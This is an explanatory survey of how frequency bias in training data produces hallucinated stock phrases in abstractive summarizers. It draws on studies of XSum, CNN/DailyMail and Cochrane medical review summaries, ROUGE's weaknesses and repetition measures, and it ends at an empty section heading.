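# Frequency Bias in Training Data as a Source of Hallucinated Phrases in Abstractive Summarization

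## What an unfaithful summary is and what frequency bias means

Abstractive summarization means automatically writing a shorter version of a text in new words. Extractive summarization, the older approach, builds the summary from sentences in the original. Language models write fluent abstractive summaries, but they sometimes add content that the original does not support, which researchers call hallucination. Some of these additions are phrases or details that were common in the models' training data. One of several proposed explanations for hallucinated summaries is frequency bias, a model's tendency to produce such common content more often than the text being summarized warrants.

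King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, made up a three-sentence news article that shows the effect. In the article, a fire in a named place burned down a building last week and killed a number of people, and investigators believe at least four people are missing. The researchers made nine versions by combining three kinds of building with three invented places, and ran each through BART, a 2019 summarization model trained on BBC news. Eight of the nine summaries mentioned arrests or people in hospital, neither of which is in the article. All nine added something unsupported about the location, and three attributed the account to the police or fire service. BBC reports of fires often do include arrests or people in hospital, and they usually attribute the account to the authorities.

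King and colleagues offer these nine outputs from one template only as an example, and they are little evidence of how often this happens. But they illustrate the whole problem, in which a fluent summary of a short source gets a stock ending from reports of other fires.

### Faithful and factual, intrinsic and extrinsic

A summary is faithful if the text it summarizes, called the source, supports everything in it. It is factual if everything in it is true. If a newspaper misreports a death toll, a summary that repeats the wrong number is faithful but not factual. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss an example of the reverse in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A BBC article covers the politician Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, and the journalist's one-sentence summary dates the election to 2016. The year is right, but the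 summary is unfaithful because the article does not give it.

Researchers disagree about whether a summary is at fault when it adds a true detail that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such an addition if it improves the summary. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, report that most researchers are more cautious, because nobody can check the addition against the source. Faithfulness is a more useful measure than factual accuracy for studying frequency bias, because a detail that is common in the training data will sometimes be true by luck, and checking only whether it is true would miss those cases.

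Hallucinations come in two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misstates the source. Ji and colleagues give the example of a source that says US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary that says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, the source describes the slow progress of COVID-19 vaccines, and the summary adds that China has already started clinical trials. The two kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart. Maynez and colleagues count "Former London mayoral candidate", applied to Goldsmith, as intrinsic because it reuses the article's own terms, even though the article only fails to confirm it. The arrests in the fire summaries are clearly extrinsic.

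### How a summarizer produces the next word

A summarization model works one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be a piece of a word). At step $t$ it takes the source $x$ and the words of the summary so far, $y_{<t}$, and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$. The probability of a whole summary is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

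Training uses sources paired with human-written reference summaries. The usual method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the model to make the reference words as probable as possible. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) defines the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as the average of $-\log p(y_t^* \mid y_{<t}^*, x)$ over the reference words $y_t^*$. A reference word with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. For a given probability, the loss is the same whether or not the source supports the word. When the reference contains "2016" and the article does not, training still raises the probability of "2016".

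Most of the models in this literature were first pretrained on a large body of general text, then fine-tuned on the task's own pairs of sources and reference summaries. A model can learn a common phrase at either stage.

A trained model can't score every possible summary because there are far too many. With the 50,000-word vocabulary that See and colleagues used, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty words. The standard search procedure, beam search, keeps only a few partial summaries at a time. At each step it extends them by every word in the vocabulary, scores the results by their probability and keeps the best few. See and colleagues kept four, so each step involved choosing among 200,000 extensions. Many systems also adjust the final scores for length. The score has no separate measure of whether the source supports a word, so a continuation can rank high simply because it usually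 follows the words before it.

Marginal probability measures that last tendency. It is $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, the probability of a word given only the summary so far, averaged over all the sources that might have led there. In practice researchers estimate it with a language model that receives no source. A high marginal probability is no sign of error in itself. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, found that BART needs no article to continue "Sadiq" with "Khan", and in a story about the London mayoral election "Khan" is correct. (The gap between a word's log-probability with the source and without it is its pointwise mutual information with the source.)

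The other quantity that recurs is conditional entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-word probabilities are:

$$H(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\log p(y \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. If four words share the probability equally, the entropy is 1.39. If one of them has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. High entropy is a sign that the model is uncertain, and van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) hypothesize in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that uncertain models fall back on words with high marginal probability. But entropy is a rough sign, because a model that splits its probability between "killed" and "dead" may be unsure only of the wording.

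### Two news datasets and a score

Much of the evidence comes from XSum. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019), in *What is this Article about?*, built it from 226,711 archived BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, with 204,045 for training and the rest split between validation and testing. Each article opens with an introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author. The dataset uses that sentence as the reference summary and, as *To Point or Not to Point* (2021) explains, the rest of the article as the source. This makes it easy to collect summaries written by professionals, but the journalist wrote the opening as part of the article and had no reason to repeat all of it later. When the opening is removed, any fact that appeared only there is missing from the source.

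CNN/DailyMail is the other standard news dataset, with 287,226 training pairs in the version that See and colleagues used. Its articles average 781 tokens. Its summaries come from the bullet-point highlights on the news sites and average 56 tokens over three or four sentences. They reuse much more of their articles' wording than XSum summaries do. Narayan and colleagues found that about 54% of the bigrams (pairs of consecutive words) in CNN and Daily Mail reference summaries do not appear in the source article, compared with 83% in XSum.

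New wording in a summary may only be paraphrase, so King and colleagues also checked twenty examples from each dataset by hand. They judged 17.8% of the words in XSum's reference summaries to be unsupported by the source, compared with 1.6% in CNN/DailyMail. The sample is tiny, but the gap is more than tenfold, so XSum results may not carry over to other kinds of summary.

Researchers usually score summaries with ROUGE, a set of measures that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced to count the n-grams and other word sequences that a generated summary shares with a human one. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order. The reference summary for the Goldsmith article has sixteen words. One model produced "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", and nine of its eleven words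 are in the reference. Precision is therefore 9/11, recall is 9/16, and their harmonic mean, the usual ROUGE-1 figure, is 0.667.

Another model's summary of the same article began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", which gets the party, the first name and the result wrong, but it still scored 0.457. ROUGE compares a summary with the reference, not with the source article. A model can therefore raise its score by reproducing phrases common in its references, even when it invents the details.

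Copying works well on CNN/DailyMail. See and colleagues used the first three sentences of each article as its summary and got a ROUGE-1 score of 40.3 out of 100, slightly above the 39.5 of their best abstractive model. On XSum, Narayan and colleagues used the first remaining sentence and got only 16.3. A model therefore has to write new text to do well on XSum, which made it the natural place to look for hallucination.

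### The 2020 human evaluation

To measure how common the problem is, Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the XSum test set and collected five summaries of each: the BBC's own and one from each of four neural systems. PtGen, by See and colleagues, was a recurrent network that can copy words from the source. TConvS2S, by Narayan and colleagues, was a convolutional network. TranS2S was a Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) trained from scratch, and BertS2S was a similar Transformer that started from the pretrained model BERT. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs and marked every unsupported span as intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

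In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the hallucinated summaries were still true. The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries, some of which contained both kinds of hallucination.

| Summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful or factual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
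| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| BBC reference | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not assessed |

Roughly three quarters of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and few were true. Even for BertS2S, the best of the four systems, annotators confirmed only about one in ten hallucinated summaries as factual. These results are for models from 2020 or earlier, so they don't measure how current systems perform.

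The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the journalists' own summaries contained unsupported content in 76.9% of cases, more often than those of PtGen and BertS2S. Maynez and colleagues presumed these summaries to be factual and left them out of the second round, which is reasonable, since the journalists knew the story. But a model that learns from these summaries to add such details doesn't have the journalists' knowledge.

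Maynez and colleagues also found that ROUGE is a weak measure of faithfulness. ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of 0.197 with the human judgments, while an automatic test of entailment, which estimates whether one text follows from another, reached 0.431. They argued that if hallucination is a problem in one-sentence summaries, it must be a problem in longer ones too. That inference seems hasty, given how much better the CNN/DailyMail articles support their references.

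The study did not measure how common the added phrases were in the training data. Extrinsic content does not come from the source, so it must come from what the model learned in training, but that is true of rare details as well as common ones.

### Three things that go by the name of frequency bias

One form of frequency bias is the reuse of a phrase that is common in the reference summaries. Xu and Durrett report that 0.5% of the summaries in XSum start with "in our series of letters from African journalists", the standard opening of a BBC column. That is about a thousand summaries, and fine-tuning on them directly teaches the model the phrase.

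Frequency bias can also come from word pairs that are common in pretraining text. Xu and Durrett gave BART the start of a summary about a woman who wanted to emulate "Kylie", without the source article. The version that was only pretrained continued with "Jenner", while the version fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail continued with the beginning of "Minogue". "Jenner" matched the source, which contained "Kylie Jenner", but the same association could supply a surname where the source has none.

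The fire summaries belong to neither group, because in them the model filled in a missing detail with a common value. Reports of fires usually include what happened to the people involved, who are often arrested or taken to hospital, but this report did not. What matters is how frequent a value is within reports on that topic, so the model has to use the source to make this particular error. A count of phrases over the whole training set could miss this bias, because a value that is very common in fire reports may not stand out overall.

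### Four tests

It is easy to find a hallucinated phrase that sounds familiar and blame frequency. Four tests make the claim harder to satisfy.

1. The phrase is common in the training data. This takes a count, and the count can surprise. Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*, found "click here for all the latest transfer news" in 73 of 11,490 summaries by PEGASUS, another pretrained summarizer, after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail. The phrase does not occur in that dataset's training set at all. It may come from pretraining text, but that would need a count of its own.

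2. The phrase appears where the source does not support it. "Nations" after "United" is frequent and nearly always right. Frequency explains a hallucination only if there is a hallucination.

3. The phrase is commoner in the model's output than in human summaries. People use formulas too. Salkar and colleagues measured how many summaries share a run of four or more words with another summary in the same set. On XSum the figure was 60% for the human summaries, 70% for the model T5, 81% for PEGASUS and 85% for BART. Longer texts offer more chances to repeat, but on XSum all three models wrote slightly shorter summaries than the journalists did, so length does not explain the gap. For scientific papers the figure was 99% for humans and models alike, and there the measure cannot detect an excess even if one exists. It also counts all repetition, supported or not, so it needs the second test beside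 it.

4. Changing the phrase's frequency changes how often it appears. The first three tests can all come out positive for a different reason. Suppose that fire reports in the training data nearly always end with a casualty or an arrest, whether or not the rest of the article supports it. A model may learn from this that a summary of a fire needs such an ending, and the habit of adding one would then be the cause of the hallucination, with frequency deciding only which ending appears. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change how often each ending occurs in the training data, hold everything else fixed, train the model again and count.

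## The same phrases in summaries of unrelated texts

A summary of a murder case should share little wording with a summary of a gadget launch. If a model writes the same long phrase in both, the phrase probably came from neither source. Salkar and colleagues used this idea to look for stock phrases in the output of fifteen summarizers, which were versions of BART, T5 and PEGASUS fine-tuned separately on each of five datasets. Two of the datasets were CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The other three paired human summaries with scientific papers, Reddit posts and reports of randomized medical trials. Each summarizer was run on the test texts of all five datasets, so 60 of the 75 combinations paired a summarizer with a kind of text it had not learned to summarize.

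### A score for repetition

Salkar and colleagues call an n-gram repeating if it has four or more words and occurs in at least two summaries in the same set. The repetition score of the set is the share of its summaries that contain a repeating n-gram. For example, a system might write "police have arrested a man after a fire in Leeds", "police have arrested a man over a stolen car" and "firefighters have rescued two dogs from a canal". The first two summaries share their first five words, and the third has no repeating n-gram, so the score is 2/3.

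This score ignores how many phrases a summary shares, and with how many others. A second score, for a single summary $i$, measures the amount of repetition:

$$R_i = \log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m} N_k + 1\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of repeating n-grams in the summary, and $N_k$ is the number of summaries that contain the $k$-th repeating n-gram. The five-word run about the arrest contains two 4-grams and one 5-gram, and each occurs in two summaries. The sum is 6, so each police summary scores $\log 7 = 1.95$, using natural logarithms. The summary about the dogs scores $\log 1 = 0$. Long shared phrases raise the score a lot because a shared run of eight words contains fifteen n-grams of four words or more.

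Neither score compares a summary with its source, so both police summaries could be accurate. To find out how much repetition is normal, Salkar and colleagues computed the same scores for the human summaries. The table gives the percentage of summaries with a repeating n-gram, for systems tested on the kind of text they were trained on.

| Kind of text | People | T5 | PEGASUS | BART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
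| Reddit | 27 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| XSum | 60 | 70 | 81 | 85 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 69 | 90 | 80 | 96 |
| Medical trials | 88 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Scientific papers | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

On Reddit, the systems repeat phrases across summaries no more than people do, probably because they copy from the posts. Only 2.7% of the word pairs in the human Reddit summaries are missing from the posts, so a model trained on those summaries learns to reuse the source's wording, which differs from post to post. On scientific papers, the score is too close to its maximum to show a difference.

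Comparing the columns of this table is safer than comparing its rows, because the test sets differ in size. They range from 466 medical summaries to 16,000 Reddit summaries, and a summary has more chances to match another in a larger set.

### How formulaic news writing is

Even summaries written by journalists often share four-word phrases. *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning* (Choubey, Fabbri et al., 2023) measured what share of the 4-grams in each XSum test summary also occur in the training summaries. The share was between 25% and 30% for the median summary, and over 70% for 819 of the 11,332 summaries.

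Longer runs of words are repeated much less often. Narayan and colleagues counted n-grams of different lengths in the XSum test summaries and found that almost none of those longer than ten words occur in the training summaries. In the more abstractive part of Newsroom, a dataset of summaries from 38 news publishers, more than 4% of n-grams of ten to fifteen words also occur in the training summaries. Some of the Newsroom summaries would fit nearly any subject if the name were changed, such as one that offers a collection of all of a newspaper's coverage of *The Exorcist*, "including articles, videos, photos, and quotes".

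By this measure XSum is fairly varied, and a model that keeps producing the same ten-word phrase is not simply imitating how BBC journalists usually write. But a very common phrase, such as the "letters from African journalists" opening, can have little effect on an average over all n-grams. The opening starts one summary in 200, but it is only one of the sixteen 8-grams in a summary of average length (23 words), so it makes up about 0.03% of all 8-grams in the dataset.

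### Phrases carried from one kind of text to another

Salkar and colleagues expected stock phrases to be easiest to recognize when a model summarizes a kind of text it was not trained on. A phrase that is normal in a scientific abstract looks wrong in a crime report, so a reader can spot it without checking the source in detail.

BART fine-tuned on scientific papers gave the clearest results. When it summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles, 143 of its 11,490 summaries contained "this paper reports the results of an investigation". One of them describes a killer in Calais who is likely to go to jail for life, and then reports the results of an investigation into the circumstances. About a dozen others contained "The past few years have seen a dramatic increase".

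PEGASUS fine-tuned on XSum did something similar with Reddit posts. One post says only that something is great and that the writer hopes a show will discuss it in the next episode. The summary begins "In our series of letters from African journalists, filmmaker and columnist", then names a writer who reflects on his time at the University of Cape Town. Another post, about business writing classes in a finance degree, got exactly the same summary. For a third, a joke about friendship with a Reddit user, the model kept the opening but replaced the columnist's name with that user's, so it used the post only to fill a gap in the formula.

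BART fine-tuned on XSum began 16 news summaries with a version of the same opening, with "African-American" in place of "African". In one, the columnist Farai Sevenzo considers the lessons of the Boston Marathon bombings. Sevenzo's name does not appear in the CNN/DailyMail data, so the model must have learned it from XSum or in pretraining.

These examples are hard to explain as misreadings, because nothing in a post about finance classes resembles a letter from an African journalist. The researchers were searching for striking cases. They sampled twenty long n-grams that each appeared in more than ten summaries and picked out those that clearly did not fit. The results show that the error occurs and include counts for particular phrases, but they do not give an overall rate of unsupported stock phrases. The setting is also artificial, since few people would use a summarizer of scientific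 papers on crime news.

This can also happen when the source and the training data are more alike, such as when both are news. Choubey and colleagues gave three summarizers trained on XSum a CNN article about the House committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. All three instead wrote about the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, which XSum's training summaries mention several times. XSum's articles end in 2017, before the attack. The invented content was plausible enough that a reader might miss it.

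### What goes with more repetition

Salkar and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 731,406 summaries to separate the influences on repetition. There were about sixteen summaries for each test text, one by a person and fifteen by the systems. The regression predicts a summary's score $R_i$ from its length, the model that wrote it, the training dataset, the test dataset and the pairing of the two datasets. The baseline is a human summary from CNN/DailyMail. Because $R_i$ is a logarithm, a coefficient of $c$ multiplies the typical count inside the logarithm (strictly, the sum plus one) by $e^c$.

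BART has a coefficient of 1.79, which corresponds to about six times as much repetition as in human summaries. T5 and PEGASUS have coefficients close to zero (−0.11 and −0.02), although both repeat more than journalists do in the earlier table. The two results can differ because the table records only whether a summary repeats anything, while the regression measures how much it repeats. The regression also estimates one effect for each model across all the datasets, including Reddit and scientific papers, where the systems and people repeated about equally.

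How much a model repeats itself across summaries also depends on its fine-tuning data. When summarizing CNN/DailyMail articles, models fine-tuned on scientific papers repeated themselves about four times as much as models fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail (a coefficient of 1.43), and those fine-tuned on medical trials did so even more. Models fine-tuned on XSum repeated themselves only somewhat more than the CNN/DailyMail models (0.24), and those fine-tuned on Reddit did so less (−0.37).

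BART's result could have been due to length, because its CNN/DailyMail summaries averaged 103 words, twice as long as the human ones. Salkar and colleagues therefore capped the length of BART's output in the settings where it had been unusually long. This cut its CNN/DailyMail average to 37 words, well below those of T5 and PEGASUS. BART's coefficient fell only to 1.60, still about a fivefold difference.

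For some later models, length accounts for much more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) applies a version of the single-summary score to 500 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, GPT-4 averaged 4.04 and the BBC's own summaries 2.91, but GPT-4 wrote about three times as many words. When the researchers cut every summary to the length of the shortest, their averages were almost equal, at 2.67 and 2.66. Llama-2, an open model from 2023, stayed higher at 2.92. But cutting removes the ends of summaries, where a stock phrase may well be. GPT-4 and Llama-2 are also old models now.

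### Does unfamiliar text cause more repetition?

Salkar and colleagues suggest that a model may default to stock phrases when it summarizes an unfamiliar kind of text. To test this, they refitted the regression without the terms for pairs of training and test datasets. The fit got worse by far more than chance would explain ($p$ well below 0.001), and they concluded that a mismatch between the two datasets is associated with more repetition.

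The test shows only that the pairing of training and test datasets matters, not in which direction, and the removed terms include matched pairs, such as XSum with XSum. The published coefficients do give a direction. For a given model and summary length, adding the coefficients for a training dataset, a test dataset and their pairing gives the expected change in $R_i$ from the baseline. The table leaves out the medical data and has matched pairs in bold.

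| Training data | CNN/DailyMail test | XSum test | Reddit test | Scientific test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/DailyMail | **0.00** | −0.37 | −0.52 | 0.55 |
| XSum | 0.24 | **−0.02** | 0.16 | 1.45 |
| Reddit | −0.37 | −0.41 | **−1.60** | 0.78 |
| Scientific papers | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.40 | **2.49** |

Models trained on XSum or Reddit repeated themselves least on the kind of text they were trained on. But models trained on scientific papers repeated themselves most on scientific papers, and those trained on CNN/DailyMail repeated themselves less on XSum and Reddit than on CNN/DailyMail. More consistently, every group repeated itself most on scientific papers, even though that test set is the smallest of the four in the table and so offers fewer chances of a match.

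The tiny $p$-value is not very informative either. With over 700,000 summaries, even a slight effect will be statistically significant. The summaries are also not independent, since sixteen of them describe each text and each score depends on the other summaries in the set. So the regression is good evidence that models and training datasets differ, but weak evidence that unfamiliar text in general makes a model fall back on stock phrases. The individual examples are better evidence for that.

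### A phrase that was not in the training data

The simplest account of frequency bias is that a model repeats word sequences that appeared often in its training data. The "letters" opening fits this account well, and Xu and Durrett traced it to fine-tuning. The 73 PEGASUS summaries with "click here for all the latest transfer news" do not fit, because the phrase is in neither the training set nor the test set of CNN/DailyMail. The model also produced the phrase on familiar text, such as a story about a young Barcelona player moving to Stoke.

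The dataset does contain similar material. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) reports that 0.47% of CNN/DailyMail's training summaries, or roughly 1,350, and 4.19% of its test summaries contain flaws such as links to other articles, placeholder text and stray web code. One summary, about the footballer Michael Carrick, ends with "READ:" and the headline of another story. A model could learn from such cases that a football summary may end with an invitation to read more. It could then take the wording from pretraining text, as Salkar and colleagues suspect, or combine wording from several training summaries.

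BART wrote "This paper reports the results of an investigation" in more than 1% of its news summaries, although the full phrase occurs in just two of the 203,037 scientific papers in the training set. Salkar and colleagues found that shorter parts of the phrase are more common. Because a summarizer generates one word at a time, each step can be likely even if the whole sequence is rare. For example, "the results of" is a common continuation of "this paper reports", and "an investigation" can follow "the results of".

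Counting exact copies of a phrase in the training data is too strict a test of frequency bias, but counting its parts is too lenient because almost any fluent phrase breaks down into common parts. Frequency explains the choice of phrase only if its parts are more common, in that position, than those of the alternatives the model did not generate. Salkar and colleagues did not make that comparison.

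Models also repeat grammatical patterns in phrases that share hardly any words. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same sequence of parts of speech. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, call such a sequence a template if it recurs often enough in a set of texts. They looked for six-word templates in summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and found them in 36% of the human summaries and about 90% of those by nine language models. Longer summaries have more room for templates, but even per word, the models used them at nearly twice the human rate or higher.

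One of the models, OLMo, has public training data, so Shaib and colleagues could check where its templates might come from. They listed the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a sample of its pretraining text. The list included 75% of OLMo's templates, but only 34% of other patterns drawn at random. Part of that gap is expected, since patterns that are common in one body of English tend to be common in another. Repeating a sentence pattern is also not an error in itself. Still, the result suggests that a model learns sentence patterns as well as exact wording from frequent text, and a search for repeated strings will miss the patterns.

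### Generic replies in dialogue

Researchers had earlier found a similar problem in chatbots. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on film subtitles to reply to a line of dialogue. Four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its output, yet only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know". The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first covers four replies and the second covers one phrase, but the gap is large.

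Their examples show how a fairly common phrase can dominate a model's output. When asked for its name, the model ranked "I don't know" above "My name is Robert" and "My name is John". The probability of a specific answer is split among many possibilities, while "I don't know" fits almost any question. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 2% and thousands of specific replies share the other 98%, none with more than 1%. A search for the most probable reply will then return "I don't know" every time. A summarizer that gets little guidance from its source could produce a stock opening in the same way.

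Li and colleagues attributed the problem partly to choosing replies by their likelihood given the message. When they penalized replies that were probable whatever the message, the variety of words in the output more than tripled, which supports their explanation for dialogue. The consequences are worse in summarization. "I don't know" is usually just a dull answer, but a summary that opens by mentioning a letter from an African journalist makes a false claim about its source.

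## Medical review summaries that repeat "insufficient evidence"

A letter from an African journalist is obviously out of place in a summary about finance classes, but a stock phrase is harder to spot in a summary of medical evidence, because the most common one, "insufficient evidence", is a plausible finding. Much of the work on this uses reviews by Cochrane, an international non-profit organization. A Cochrane systematic review gathers the trials on a clinical question, such as whether a drug relieves migraine, and its abstract includes a short section called "Authors' conclusions". The summarizer receives the abstracts of the trials and must write that section.

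Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, built the dataset from 4,528 reviews. On average, a review covers ten trials, each with an abstract of about 245 words, and has a 75-word conclusion. The researchers used BART, which accepts only 1,024 tokens, so the model received less than half of the abstract text for a typical review.

One of their examples concerns inhaled antibiotics for cystic fibrosis. The Cochrane authors concluded that treatment "probably improves lung function and reduces exacerbation rate", with the best evidence for tobramycin. BART's summary described the antibiotics as effective, left out tobramycin and both outcomes, and stated in two sentences that further trials were needed. That statement isn't wrong, since the Cochrane authors also wanted more evidence, but it would fit almost any review.

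### The 2022 shared task

Wang, DeYoung and Wallace (2022), in *Overview of MSLR2022*, report on a public competition in which teams trained systems on a slightly larger version of this dataset and submitted summaries for a hidden test set. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, collected 4,658 summaries that ten systems, including the organizers' baselines, generated for the 470 test reviews. They closely studied six of the systems, all fine-tuned on the Cochrane summaries. The table gives the eight-word phrase that each of the six repeated most and the percentage of its summaries that contain it.

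| Summaries by | Share (%) | Most repeated phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cochrane authors | 1.5 | "the conclusions of the review once assessed." |
| LED-base-16k | 9.4 | "there is insufficient evidence to support or refute" |
| ITTC-1 | 18.7 | "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" |
| BART-large | 22.8 | "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" |
| SciSpace | 55.5 | "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" |
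| BART (baseline) | 59.1 | "there is insufficient evidence from randomised controlled trials" |
| ITTC-2 | 65.1 | "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" |

In the first row, the full stop counts as a word. The Cochrane authors' most repeated phrase appears in about seven of the 470 reviews, compared with about 306 for ITTC-2's.

Wang and colleagues give several other percentages, which count different things:

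- Some seven-word phrases occur in up to 70% of one system's summaries. This is the share of summaries that contain one particular phrase, as in the table.
- For some systems, the repetition rate for ten-word phrases is over 80%. This is the share of summaries that have any ten-word phrase in common with another summary by the same system. For the human summaries it is negligible.
- Up to 90% of the long repeated phrases also occur in the training summaries. This is a share of phrases, not of summaries. The overlap with the trial abstracts is close to zero.

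The last result is good evidence of where the phrases came from, but weaker evidence that they are wrong. A report of a single trial has little reason to discuss whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient, so the exact wording of a correct conclusion could also be absent from the abstracts.

Seven-word phrases that recur in the human test summaries are about as common there as in the training summaries. In the generated summaries, some are up to 500 times as common as in training. At that rate, a phrase found in one training summary in 1,000 would appear in half of the generated summaries. The 500-fold increase is the largest, not a typical one, and such ratios are sensitive to small changes when the training count is low.

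Frequency in the training data can't fully explain this repetition, since the six systems learned from the same Cochrane summaries but their rates range from 9% to 65%. ITTC-1 and ITTC-2 are versions of the same model by the same team. They differ in whether the model gives special attention to markers around the medical terms in the input or to the terms themselves, yet ITTC-2 repeats its most common phrase more than three times as often as ITTC-1. The systems could learn the phrase from the training data, but something in each system's design affected how often it used the phrase.

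### Short phrases and long ones

Wang and colleagues contrast their result with that of Salkar and colleagues, who they say found fairly similar repetition in human and generated summaries. This is not quite accurate, because Salkar and colleagues described the systems' repetition rates for medical reviews as markedly higher than the human rate of 88%.

The gap looks small because a shared run of only four words counts as repetition. Almost every medical conclusion shares a phrase as short as "in the treatment of" with another, so even a system that repeated itself in every summary could exceed the human rate by only 12 percentage points. With ten-word phrases, the human rate drops to almost zero, while some systems stay above 80%. The two studies agree once we account for phrase length.

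Salkar and colleagues also found the medical formula in summaries of non-medical texts. "However, there is insufficient evidence to" appeared in 1,086 of 6,440 summaries of scientific papers, or 17%. One applied it to lattice simulations in particle physics. A news summary about the Apple Watch going on sale included the phrase "but there is a lack of evidence to support" in reference to the decision to sell it through online orders.

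### How a stock phrase changes a finding

In summaries of medical reviews, the phrase "insufficient evidence" can replace a result. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez et al., 2023) discusses a Cochrane review of ibuprofen for children with migraine. One trial in the review found the drug twice as likely as acetaminophen to stop a migraine within two hours, and another found it effective and well tolerated. The review cited low-quality evidence from two small trials and concluded that the drug "appears to improve pain freedom for the acute treatment of children with migraine".

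Suppose a summarizer instead wrote: "There is insufficient evidence to support the use of ibuprofen for the acute treatment of children with migraine." The sentence is fluent and names the correct drug, patients and illness. But it replaces a cautious finding of benefit with a finding that nobody can recommend the drug, and a doctor who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

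ROUGE would not catch this error. The Cochrane review's sentence has 23 words and the invented summary has 18, of which 11 match, giving a ROUGE-1 score of 0.54. A better summary, "Ibuprofen may relieve migraine pain in children, but both trials were small", has six matching words out of twelve and scores 0.34. Words such as "evidence", "treatment" and "of" raise the score for almost any medical review, whatever the trials found.

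This happened in the competition. Its second dataset, MS², includes a background section explaining each review's research question. When the organizers submitted that section unchanged as the summary, it got a ROUGE-1 score of 0.268, slightly above the 0.263 and 0.264 of two baseline models trained for the task.

### Automatic scores against human judges

Wang and colleagues had annotators compare about 100 summaries from each of the six systems with the Cochrane authors' conclusions. The annotators recorded whether the two matched in topic (patients, treatment and outcome), direction of effect and strength of claim. Separately, five raters chose the summary in each pair that better reflected the Cochrane conclusions. The table lists the systems from least to most repetitive, and a rank of 1 is best.

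| System | Top phrase (%) | ROUGE rank | Topic rank | Direction rank | Preference rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LED-base-16k | 9.4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| ITTC-1 | 18.7 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| BART-large | 22.8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| SciSpace | 55.5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| BART (baseline) | 59.1 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| ITTC-2 | 65.1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

ITTC-2 repeated its stock phrase most often, scored highest on ROUGE and scored lowest on agreement about the direction of the effect. Across the six systems, more repetition went with worse agreement on direction (a rank correlation of 0.94). The systems ranked in the same order on strength of claim. Six systems is a very small sample, but one would expect this pattern if the stock phrase were replacing real findings.

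The evidence linking repetition to a high ROUGE score is much weaker. The link holds for five of the systems, but the BART baseline repeated itself in 59% of its summaries and came last on ROUGE. The scores are also close together. On the full test set, all six systems had ROUGE-L scores between 0.173 and 0.197, and they ranked in a different order. It is safer to conclude that ROUGE does not penalize stock conclusions than that it reliably rewards them. For individual summaries, the correlation between ROUGE and agreement on direction was 0.007.

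Wallace and colleagues had seen the same weakness two years earlier. Their five versions of BART had nearly the same ROUGE-L scores on the test set, from 0.265 to 0.269. A doctor rated 100 summaries from each version on a separate set of reviews. For each version, between 34 and 54 of the summaries agreed moderately or strongly with the Cochrane conclusions, in the doctor's judgment.

Human preference is also an unreliable safeguard. The raters ranked ITTC-2 second overall, although it was the worst of the six on direction. It was also the most fluent, and raters probably notice clumsy wording or the wrong patient group more easily than a wrong conclusion.

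### When "insufficient evidence" is correct

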